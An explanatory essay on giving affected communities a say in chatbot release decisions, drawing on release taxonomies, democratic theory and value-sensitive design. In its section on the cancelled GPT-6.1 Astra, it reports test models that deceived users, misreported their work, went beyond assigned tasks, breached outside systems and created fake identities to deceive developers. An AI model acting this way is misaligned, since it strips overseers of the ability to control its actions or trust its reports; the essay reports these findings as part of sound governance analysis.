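# Giving affected communities a say in the release of conversational AI systems

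## What is decided when a chatbot is released, and who can be harmed?

A chatbot, or conversational AI system, is a program that holds open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text they are given. People use them to draft letters, write software, find company, and sometimes get help in an emergency.

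The company that builds a chatbot, its developer, normally makes the release decision. This covers whether, when, to whom and in what form to offer a chatbot, a new version or a new feature, and whether to withdraw it. An affected community is a group of people, users or not, who share a characteristic or situation that exposes them to harm from a chatbot's behaviour. Examples include teenagers, people with an eating disorder and members of a religious minority. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that the people whom AI systems most affect and exploit rarely work in large technology companies.

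### The forms of release

Solaiman sorted releases into six levels by how much access outsiders get: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, offered through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let more people inspect a system and share power over it, but they also make it harder for the developer to control misuse.

The most closed option is for the developer to keep the system to itself, as Google did in 2020 with its research chatbot Meena. Its makers cited safety challenges as their reason for not offering an outside demonstration. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues noted in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) that this made it hard for other researchers to reproduce the work.

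A model can affect outsiders before anyone has decided to release it, because developers test models internally and use them for their own work. For GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September 2026, OpenAI described a safety evaluation that could block even internal use. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists two earlier incidents with the company's test models, both involving agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. In June an agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and in July others breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

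A limited demonstration is a slightly wider release. Dinan and colleagues imagine a research team that puts a password-protected chat window on a website, sets a minimum age, and closes the chat after a certain number of people have tried it.

In a staged release, the developer expands the audience or the size of the model in steps. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. The release of GPT-6 Astra was faster. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers "in the coming days". A slower release exposes fewer people to a fault before the developer finds it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024)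 adds the practical reason that the developer can easily update or shut down every copy while a few selected customers use the system on the developer's own servers.

Most people use a chatbot through the developer's own app or through another company's product that connects to the model through an application programming interface (API). Someone using a pharmacy's help page, for example, may be talking to a well-known model without knowing who developed it. Either way, the developer can monitor use, set limits and cut off access.

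A developer loses control of a chatbot when it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with sufficient hardware can use to run the model. Samaa TV quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as giving this reason for delaying an open model, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Weights can also leak before the developer chooses to release them. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

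Developers can make separate release decisions for different features of the same model. For example, OpenAI planned to make GPT-6 Astra widely available but at first restrict its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

Solaiman's levels describe access at launch, but the system behind an app keeps changing afterwards. Its developer can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not see), adjust the classifiers that screen for dangerous content, or route some questions to a different model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent update" for such a change when it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not disclose it. They scored the public disclosures of nine providers, which averaged 44 per cent of the available points, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. One person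 did the scoring and a co-author audited it against the evidence, so small differences between companies deserve little weight. More importantly, all nine scored zero on one point, because none published enough for an outsider to verify that the system now answering users is the one that the safety documents describe.

Finally, a developer can retire a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which some users had grown attached to. Abraham and Bucknall say providers should disclose their retirement policies, among other things.

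### Three kinds of unsafe behaviour

Dinan and colleagues, who also proposed a framework for deliberating about release, named three ways in which a chatbot's replies can do harm.

- **The instigator effect.** The chatbot itself produces offensive or harmful content. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay in March 2016 and shut it down the same month because of its offensive language.
- **The yea-sayer effect.** The chatbot goes along with something harmful that the user has said. When a tester told Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(".
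- **The impostor effect.** The chatbot gives unfit advice where safety depends on it. A research subject told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The subject concluded that drinking was fine until ten, a misunderstanding that the researchers judged could have ended in death.

Filtering the training data helps with the instigator effect but does much less for the other two, because their danger depends on the situation. For example, "I agree with you!" is harmless in itself but can be harmful as a reply to some messages.

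The three effects also differ in who can recognise them. Offence depends on the audience. Another example is a chatbot that read out a news item declaring Santa Claus dead, which matters only if a small child is listening. Whether a reply amounts to agreeing with a slur can vary between cultures. Bad medical advice, however, often does damage that a doctor can measure. A developer could probably catch much of the impostor effect by hiring clinicians, but its staff may not recognise the instigator and yea-sayer effects until someone from the affected group points them out.

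This list dates from 2021 and was based on chatbots that were crude by today's standards. It covers only what a chatbot says. Dinan and colleagues deliberately left out leaks of private information and poorer service for some groups, and they were not writing about agents that take actions such as breaking into a government portal.

### Users and indirect stakeholders

In the Siri example, the user was the person in danger. When a user complained to Zo about women, the chatbot's sympathetic reply insulted people outside the conversation. They were indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are affected by its use. Parents whose child dies after a chatbot has gone along with a suicidal plan are in the same position. Australians with a stake in how their health system's data is protected were also in that position, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

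Developers can easily overlook people who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) points out that in technology design "the public" may mean only present or future end users, while more recent writing on participation in AI includes everyone a system affects. Participation is any arrangement by which people outside the developer contribute to a decision, from hearing about it to making it. A developer that invites only its users to participate will hear from people who already find the product worth using.

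The split also makes it harder to weigh good against harm. Dinan and colleagues describe a companion chatbot that comforts millions of lonely people and harms a handful. If the people it comforted were also the ones at risk, they could choose for themselves once informed. When the harm falls on other people, users cannot consent on their behalf, so someone, currently the developer, has to decide how much harm to a few people is justified by comforting many.

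### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows the usual procedure, although the outcome was unusual. The model was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It was meant to run ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming agent, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

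The evidence came from [internal testing], according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Stanciuc writes that the new model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond its assigned task without asking for further directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

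OpenAI itself decided to hold back its latest model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by NPR, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. The decision came one day before the annual conference for software developers, which was bad timing for business and is some evidence that the safety tests influenced the decision. The story calls it a delay, while others call it a cancellation. Both words fit because OpenAI scrapped this version but intends to build later ones on the same underlying model.

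Outsiders helped examine the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that external and internal testers had tried to defeat the model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's launch. The outside testers supplied expert evidence about security, which differs from what an affected community would contribute, and they did not decide whether to release the model.

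In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" choice to scrap the model, but finds it alarming that the choice was OpenAI's at all. He bases his argument on the incentives to release. Having the best model on the market is profitable, some users responded to the news by promising to switch to the rival developer Anthropic, and a competitor might release what OpenAI had held back. Those users put pressure on OpenAI to release sooner. People who do not use ChatGPT cannot press for a later release by cancelling a subscription.

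Jackson worries about cases in which a developer wants to release a model and someone else has grounds to object. He would give governments the power to assess models and decide. That would take the final decision away from the company without necessarily giving the people at risk any say in it. One reader replied beneath the article that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This is fair when the creator thinks the model is unsafe, since few people would force a company to launch such a product, but it doesn't address the cases Jackson worries about.

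### Degrees of participation

People affected by a decision can have anything from no part in it to a veto over it. Sherry Arnstein, writing about US city planning in 1969, arranged the possibilities as a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism because citizens may listen and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only partnership, delegated power and, at the top, citizen control give them a real share in the decision.

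The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body where Groves and colleagues worked, drew on the ladder to create a five-level scale for decisions about data. The levels also apply fairly well to chatbots.

| Level | The institute's example | What it could mean for a chatbot launch |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publishing model cards, short documents that describe a model | The developer announces known faults before launch |
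| Consult | User research, consumer surveys | The developer asks a patients' group for comments and keeps the decision |
| Involve | Public deliberation, panels of people with lived experience (knowledge of a condition gained by living with it) | A panel questions the developer's staff and reports before they decide |
| Collaborate | Joint institutions such as data trusts | The developer and community groups write the launch conditions together |
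| Empower | Citizen-led governance boards | A board can stop the launch |

Public participation barely reached the level of informing with GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it.

A level of influence means little until one knows which decision it applies to. Consider people who have lived through a suicidal crisis. They might help a developer write realistic test conversations, which is influence over design, meaning what the developer builds and how it looks for faults. They might persuade the developer to have the chatbot offer a human helpline sooner, which is influence over behaviour. If the chatbot then fails their tests and the developer launches it anyway, they had no influence over release, however closely they collaborated on design. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 12 people in 2022 and 2023, nine of them practitioners in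 commercial AI labs, concluded that participation in the labs gave participants no decision-making power.

A group can also easily lose its influence over a chatbot's behaviour without noticing. A developer can adopt the group's advice on how to answer someone in crisis and then change the system prompt a month later. Unless the developer discloses the change, the group has no reliable way to tell whether the chatbot still follows its advice.

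## Why should people who may be harmed have a say?

Harming people can be wrong whether or not anyone asked them first. Failing to ask them is a further wrong only if they had a claim to be heard. The broadest version of that claim is the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Warren (2017) traces the principle to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because, without one, they are probably at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

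### Who counts as affected?

Theorists hoped the all-affected principle would solve the boundary problem, which is that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first agreeing on who may vote. If membership depends on who is affected, no earlier vote is needed. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives a careful version, in which competent adults have an equal right to participate if and only if the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. Only harmful effects count.

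In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, then ideally virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to launch a companion chatbot that would harm some people with eating disorders. If it launches, those people are affected and should have had a vote. If it doesn't, nobody's situation changes, so on a strict reading nobody had a right to vote. Who gets a vote would then depend on the result of the vote. To avoid this, Goodin included everyone whom any of the available options could affect. The money and working hours for a launch could instead go into something else, such as a vaccine, so the people the vaccine would save also have a stake in the launch. Goodin conceded that giving virtually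 everyone a vote was impractical and called for the nearest workable arrangement.

Lagerspetz replies that an ideal without boundaries is no guide to where to draw them. Enlarging the electorate does not always bring it closer to the ideal. The reasons against a worldwide vote on a chatbot may also apply to a vote among all its users.

Goodin thought that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake in a decision would vote at random and cancel one another out, leaving the affected people to decide. But if a million unaffected people voted at random alongside 1,000 affected people, one side would lead by more than 1,000 votes among the million about a third of the time. The thousand would then lose about one decision in six, even if they were unanimous. Lagerspetz's more serious objection is that people vote on other people's business out of prejudice, mistakes and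 "nosy" preferences about how others should live, not at random. If 51 per cent of the million liked a chatbot that mocked the thousand, they would outvote the rest of the million by 20,000, too many for the thousand to overturn.

### Narrowing the electorate

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how their life goes, and feeling strongly about it does not by itself give them a stake. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a great deal to lose.

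They also prove a short theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a concave function, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for what is best for them, the option with the higher sum of f(I) over all people always wins, because the weighted votes for an option add up to the gains from choosing it and the weighted votes against it add up to the losses. For example, ignoring f, suppose a launch would benefit 1,000 users by 1 unit each and cost 10 other people 200 units each. The launch would win by 1,000 to 10 with equal votes but lose by 1,000 to 2,000 with weighted votes.

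Weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake requires someone to measure the stakes before the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people often know roughly how large the stakes are without knowing which option each voter prefers. That seems right for some chatbot decisions. People who have been suicidal clearly have more at stake in how a chatbot answers someone in crisis than people who use it for recipes. Lagerspetz objects that politics is largely a dispute about whose interests a decision affects and how much, so that dispute would have to be settled before the votes could be weighted. He also recalls that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes according to the taxes they paid, on the grounds that public decisions affected the rich more. A developer with billions invested in a model could use the same argument. Measuring stakes by flourishing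 instead of money blocks that argument, but gives a lot of power to whoever does the measuring.

Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that needs no official measurement. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. A person with an eating disorder could use most of hers on decisions about chatbots. This would work only if there were many decisions to vote on, and a single company's launches may not provide enough.

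Another way to narrow the electorate is to give votes only to people who must obey the resulting rule. Olympe de Gouges reasoned like this during the French Revolution when she argued that women should be able to enter the legislature because they could be sent to the scaffold. This all-subjected principle suits states, although it would extend the vote beyond their borders. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting and terrorism, so many foreigners would also get a vote. The principle suits chatbots badly because a developer's terms of use bind only its users. A member of a religious minority whom the chatbot insults in somebody else's conversation has no rule to obey and would therefore have no vote.

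Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for equal votes but keeps a weaker version. When an organisation's decision significantly affects someone's life, that person has a prima facie right to be heard, which other considerations can outweigh. This may mean being informed and consulted, being able to complain or sue, or sometimes being able to demand that the organisation reconsider. Many organisations already do something like this, usually by hearing representatives of groups rather than giving each individual equal power.

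Hearing from the people who would be significantly affected suits a chatbot company much better than holding a worldwide ballot. The company would still have to decide who those people are, but its mistakes would matter less. Listening to someone who isn't significantly affected takes some time, whereas giving a million such people a vote can change the decision.

### What affected people know

Even a developer that only wants a safe product has a reason to consult people who may be harmed. Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* that local knowledge makes AI more effective and less harmful. For example, someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may see that a daily calorie target, harmless to most people, would make the illness worse.

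Research on risk perception gives a related reason. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) cites studies from 1994 and 2000 in which white men rated the same hazards as less risky than other people did. It concludes that anyone who collects estimates of a chatbot's risks should pay attention to who is giving them. If most of a launch team tends to give low ratings, its members will agree with one another and may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

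The studies do not show which group is right. Bergman and colleagues write that white men "(under)estimate" risks, but the gap between the groups could equally mean that the other group overestimates them. Both groups could also be right about their own lives, if the hazard threatens white men less. The studies are also much older than current chatbots. Race and sex are poor substitutes for experience of a particular harm. A white man who has had anorexia, for example, probably knows more about dangerous diet advice than a woman who has not.

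Some people defend consulting large numbers of people by appealing to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the correct option, the majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows. When each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain that the theorem may not help, because real voters influence one another and may not be competent, and because it could also be used to defend consulting a panel of experts. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a chatbot's replies make relapses more common is such a question, but how many relapses are tolerable may not be.

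Voting is a poor way to find faults. Suppose 20 people from an affected community each have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous reply. The chance that at least one of them notices is 88 per cent, but the chance that most of them do is close to zero. A developer that wants to use their knowledge should let any one of them report a problem, and then check the report.

The usual objection is that affected people are not competent to decide. It is strongest when a launch depends on technical facts, such as how often a safeguard fails, and a confident mistake could kill people. People can also misjudge their own interests, as Steingrüber and Baum acknowledge. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that expertise helps someone judge whether a plan will achieve its goal, but gives them no right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still have more influence than others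 by persuading them. Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work, for instance by asking people which considerations matter and letting experts add any they missed. Patients could then identify the replies that would endanger them, and engineers could measure how often the chatbot gives such replies. The competence objection is a good reason not to let patients set a safety filter's threshold by vote, but it does not justify failing to ask them what the filter should catch.

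### Comfort for millions, grave harm to a few

Better knowledge helps a developer predict harm but does not determine whether the harm is acceptable. Bergman and colleagues observe that different ethical systems will lead to different conclusions about the companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. In a hypothetical case, people could disagree about whether giving two million lonely users some comfort each would justify the deaths of ten people who would otherwise have lived.

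A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses. Suppose a launch would comfort two million users and cause ten deaths. If one death is 100,000 times as bad as one user's comfort is good, the deaths outweigh the comfort of only one million users, so the developer should launch. If a death is 300,000 times as bad, they outweigh the comfort of three million, and it should not. The answer depends on a ratio that nobody knows how to measure, and at present the company that profits from the launch would choose it.

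Someone who puts rights first would say that the ten had a right to life that other people's comfort cannot outweigh, however many people are comforted. This view protects small groups, but a right against every risk of death would also rule out cars. A more workable right would cover only serious dangers that the developer could reasonably have avoided. It would forbid a launch with a known, fixable fault but might permit one with a small remaining risk.

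A third approach, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires that a decision be justifiable to each person individually. Small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a great loss to one. A user who would miss some comfort has a much weaker complaint than someone who would die, so the developer should withhold the chatbot. But if all the victims will be users and nobody can tell in advance which ones, each user accepts a 1 in 200,000 risk of death in return for company. Many would think that reasonable, just as they accept the risk of driving to see friends. If the victims are not users, they face the risk without the benefit, and their complaint is strong again. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them. There may also be lonely people who would die without the chatbot, and their complaint against withholding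 it would be as strong as anyone's.

Users may also consent to something that harms them. Bergman and colleagues imagine an AI companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, even when this feeds an unhealthy dependence. They ask whether such a system should be regulated like a drug or whether users are the best judges of how to use it.

The argument so far supports protecting the few, which a kind developer could do without consulting them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that because reasonable people disagree about ethics and nobody can prove who is right, a developer cannot justify its choice just by calling it correct. Letting the affected people share in the choice would give it a political justification. Steingrüber and Baum think this may not be enough, since a critic can still ask whether a chatbot's built-in values coerce anyone, and whether a democratic procedure would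 make that coercion legitimate. Consultation also has a practical advantage, because people who have lived through a crisis might suggest a change that protects the ten with little downside for everyone else. The developer may then not have to choose between the ten and the millions.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that listening to affected people matters even if it does not improve the result, because it is part of treating them as equals. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may have discovered that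 the division was already the best one available. But if people feel better treated even when nothing changes, a company can gain goodwill from a consultation it means to ignore. This is one form of participation-washing, which means presenting token or unpaid involvement as if it gave people real influence.

### The case against sharing the decision

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He favours democratic control but would achieve it by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

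Himmelreich's main argument is that participation needs to be justified because it takes money and time and can lead to worse decisions. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he thinks coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it, but he argues that AI adds none of these. When a court uses an algorithm, for example, the court does the coercing, and it had that power before.

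Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because they can no longer opt out of it. This stretches the word "coerce", since people cannot easily opt out of electricity either. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply about pervasive effects, arguing that social media and search engines could not affect so many lives without their algorithms. A chatbot that talks with millions of people every day is similar, because no older institution held those conversations. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) may answer the point about cooperation by arguing that society produces the data behind AI and should own it collectively. That would give a claim to everyone who has written anything online, but no special claim to the people most at risk.

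Himmelreich's conditions also concern who may share in power, but people can be entitled to a hearing without being entitled to a share in power. A company does not govern the people who live next to its factory, but they can reasonably expect it to hear their objections before it stores explosives there.

His objection about resources is harder to answer. The most marginalised people often lack the time, money and connections to take part, so better-off people are more likely to turn up and speak for everyone. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants. Payment makes up for lost wages, but someone in the middle of a crisis may be unable to attend even if paid. Where people still cannot take part effectively, Wielinga and Buijsman want decision-makers to find other ways of learning about their needs.

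Himmelreich also considers participation the wrong kind of response to injustice. This objection has some force, because inviting a group to a meeting is no substitute for stopping a chatbot from insulting them.

He also objects that participation duplicates existing governance. One could go further and argue that people should have their say through elected governments. These answer to all their voters, whereas a company can choose whom to invite and a patients' group has no mandate from the public. If a chatbot is too dangerous, the legislature can ban it. This is a strong argument against letting a panel overrule the law. It is a weaker argument for excusing developers from listening, because the law usually permits many different launches and leaves the developer to choose among them. National elections also leave out foreigners. An Australian harmed by an American chatbot has no vote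 in the United States. Lagerspetz thinks that being affected by American decisions gives her no right to one, though it may oblige the US government to consider her interests. Wielinga and Buijsman add that a system can still oppress a minority after an elected government has approved it, if nobody gave the minority's views due weight.

Developers can also appeal to their freedom to publish. Novelists do not need the approval of the communities they write about, and literature would be much poorer if they did. Releasing a model also lets other researchers build on it. Giving communities a say could lead to censorship, because some groups would object to a chatbot that discusses homosexuality with people who want to discuss it. Lagerspetz would not count such nosy preferences as harms, but admits that it is difficult to define harm so that it excludes them without becoming paternalistic. The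 appeal to freedom to publish is weaker for a commercial service that answers a particular person in distress, because this is closer to giving advice than to printing a book. A developer that must listen to communities before launching a system can still launch it, unless somebody else holds a veto.

Finally, a defender of the market would say that dissatisfied customers can leave, but leaving is often a poor substitute for having a say in safety decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that it can replace having a voice in large anonymous groups, provided the decision does not have to reflect people's interests in much detail, but safety decisions often do. A developer learns from a cancelled subscription that a user has left, but not that its chatbot had praised her for fasting.

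### A hearing, a vote, a veto or compensation

The strongest case is for giving affected people a hearing. It rests on the weaker right that Lagerspetz defends and on the practical value of what these people know. The main objections don't defeat it, because a hearing leaves the decision with the developer. A hearing is only worthwhile if it happens while the developer can still change its plans. Wielinga and Buijsman also want decision-makers to consider people's needs seriously and to show clearly that they do.

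A vote makes sense when a dispute is about values and it is clear who should vote. For example, people with eating disorders could vote on whether a chatbot should refuse all their questions about calories or answer some of them, since they would bear most of the consequences. Voting works badly for the launch of a general chatbot, because almost everyone could claim to be affected, and satisfied users would outvote the people at risk unless the votes were weighted.

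Maas and Moreno Inglés want affected people to be able to refuse a system altogether, an option that participants in AI projects seldom get. The proportional principle supports a full veto for a community when nobody else has much at stake, as with a chatbot built only for the members of one patients' association. If every community affected by a product like ChatGPT had a veto, any one of them could take it away from millions of other people. The argument from rights supports a narrower power to block a launch until the developer has fixed a particular grave and avoidable danger. Somebody other than the developer would have to judge whether the danger was grave and avoidable.

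Compensation suits people whom a chatbot harms without benefiting, such as bereaved parents who never used it. It also makes careless launches more expensive. But no payment can compensate the person who died, and a promise to pay afterwards gives nobody a say in whether the chatbot is launched.

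## How can a release decision include affected people?

Developers who accept that affected people deserve a hearing must still decide whom to ask, about what, and when. In 2021 Dinan and colleagues proposed eight steps for deciding whether and how to release a chatbot, including seeking outside views. The same seven researchers published a shorter, revised version in 2022 as Bergman and colleagues. Three of them worked at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta between the two papers, and the others at Heriot-Watt University, Bocconi University and elsewhere. They wrote for research teams, before ChatGPT existed, so a company with millions of users would have to adapt some of their advice.

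### Value-sensitive design

The eight steps apply value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and others have developed since the mid-1990s. Designers identify the people a technology will affect, find out what those people value, and turn the values into technical requirements. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) defines a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life, from privacy to morning tea. It also criticises designers for often ignoring indirect stakeholders. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, have thought about the hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses who use the records, but too little about patients' privacy.

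The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Friedman and her colleagues used it to study a large office screen that showed a live view of a public plaza, as a possible substitute for a window. In the conceptual investigation, they identified whom the screen would affect and which values were at stake, and realised that people crossing the plaza would appear on it without knowing. In the empirical investigation, they surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. In the preliminary results, people shown on the screen were more worried than those watching it about who might see the images. More women than men were concerned about their privacy. If the researchers had asked only the office workers, they would have underestimated the objections.

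A technical investigation looks at how a technology's properties help or hinder a value. For instance, a blurred video link between offices protects people's privacy better than a sharp one, but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is around. With a chatbot, the conceptual work might show that people with eating disorders and their families have a stake in how it talks about food. The empirical work would include interviewing them, and the technical work would include measuring how often the chatbot recommends fasting to someone who has mentioned anorexia.

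Designers are supposed to move back and forth between the three. In another project, Friedman's group built browser tools that let people accept or refuse cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. When the group evaluated the tools, it concluded that constant requests could make people agree automatically, so it added "minimal distraction" to its criteria for informed consent. A developer that leaves its interviews until the week before a launch has no time to make this kind of change.

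Choosing whom to interview is difficult. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) advise designers to list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can, then give priority to groups whom the technology affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Designers should also explain why they left anyone out. According to *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), everyone on Earth could in theory be an indirect stakeholder, and the method leaves researchers to decide whom to prioritise. Goodin met a similar difficulty when he tried to work out who should vote. A team in which nobody has had an eating disorder may not think to list people with eating disorders.

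### Planning and testing

Dinan and colleagues explain their steps by following an imaginary research team through two releases. The team has trained a model on mostly English conversations from the internet. In the first case it wants to publish the weights, so that other academics can reproduce its work and build on it. In the second it also wants to put a small demonstration on a website, where people without technical training can see what the model can and cannot do.

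The team first writes down the intended use of the release and who will benefit, and later checks whether its aims have drifted. It also asks whether those aims require releasing the model in this form. Teaching the public about the limits of chatbots, for example, may require a demonstration but not publishing the weights. The team should also consider unintended uses, such as somebody building a product on a model meant for research.

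The next step is to consider the audience. If the team publishes the weights, it cannot easily predict how many people will use them, but most will probably need some technical knowledge. With the demonstration, the team can control the number of users, but they may misunderstand what the model can do. The audience's culture also matters. For example, English speakers can make a request polite by adding "please", but Arabic speakers might find this awkward or even rude between close friends.

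The audience is everyone who will use the model, whether or not the team intended them to, so a team could describe the audience perfectly without considering any indirect stakeholders.

The team may identify affected people when it *envisions impact* by listing possible benefits and harms. It can look at what followed similar releases, or ask how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia. Dinan and colleagues warn against basing the decision only on imagined harms, because the team should judge the overall impact.

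In the fourth step, *impact investigation*, the team measures how often and in what circumstances the model misbehaves. Dinan and colleagues published software for this, with some tests that run automatically and others that rely on human judges. The tests only partially cover the three kinds of unsafe behaviour, and Dinan and colleagues stress that the tests can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that a model has none.

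For the demonstration, they suggest a trial with a small audience that roughly matches the make-up of the intended audience. Such a trial is good for finding common problems but is likely to miss those that affect a small group. If 1 per cent of the intended audience has a particular condition, a random trial group of 50 people has about a 60 per cent chance of including nobody with that condition. A developer worried about these people has to recruit them deliberately.

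### Wider viewpoints

The clearest opportunity for affected people to contribute is the fifth step, *wider viewpoints*, in which the team seeks outside opinions. Both papers recommend seeking these opinions throughout a project, and above all when deciding on the release.

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues wrote that a team considering a release could consult individuals or communities whom the research might affect. Their examples were less ambitious, and a team could follow all of them without meeting anyone at serious risk. A team that publishes its model's weights might talk informally with researchers or potential users outside its own institution, or hold a workshop. A team that runs a demonstration might collect feedback from people who try it.

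In 2022 Bergman and colleagues added that researchers could contact stakeholder and advocacy groups "where possible", and that the demonstration team might consult "expert representatives of social groups". They also pointed readers to research on participatory methods. This is an improvement, since a team that followed the new advice might well call an eating-disorder charity. But it is only advice. The team chooses whom to approach and can ignore what they say without giving a reason, so this counts as consultation on the Ada Lovelace Institute's scale.

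Both papers recommend input from "community or domain experts". The phrase probably means community members or subject experts, although it could also mean experts on a community. Under the first interpretation, a team could follow the recommendation by consulting a psychiatrist and no patients.

Research on medical implants gives a reason to consult affected people as well as specialists. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews with 13 heart patients about ways to protect their implants from hackers. A password would keep strangers out, but hospital staff would need to find it if the patient were unconscious. When the researchers discussed this problem at security conferences, specialists often suggested tattooing the password on the patient. Six of the 11 patients whose ratings the researchers could classify disliked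 the idea of a visible tattoo. One, who was Jewish, associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps.

Denning and colleagues had anticipated this objection, so experts can sometimes predict what affected people will say. But the specialists who kept suggesting tattoos apparently had not anticipated it. Ten of the 12 patients who gave a usable answer were unconcerned that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, although researchers had shown two years earlier that this was possible with one model. The patients may have been right about their own implants, because the researchers also considered the current risk low. But designing protection for future implants required technical knowledge that few patients had.

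### Policies, transparency and feedback

The team then sets *policies* to limit harm. It could publish the weights under a restrictive licence or give them only to people who apply, although judging the applications might take a lot of work. It could also release the model in stages, which Bergman and colleagues think works best if users have plenty of chances to comment during the process. For the demonstration, the team could withdraw access if it discovered a new danger. Affected people could contribute a good deal to these policies, because they may object to a launch under some conditions and accept it under others.

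*Transparency* means giving people enough information to decide whether to use the model. The team would publish a model card with the weights. Visitors to the demonstration would get a shorter notice covering who is responsible for the model, what it is for, what harm it might do and how to report problems. The team should also tell visitors clearly that they are talking to a machine. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which privacy notices of medium length informed people best, so a very long list of warnings might protect the developer better than the user.

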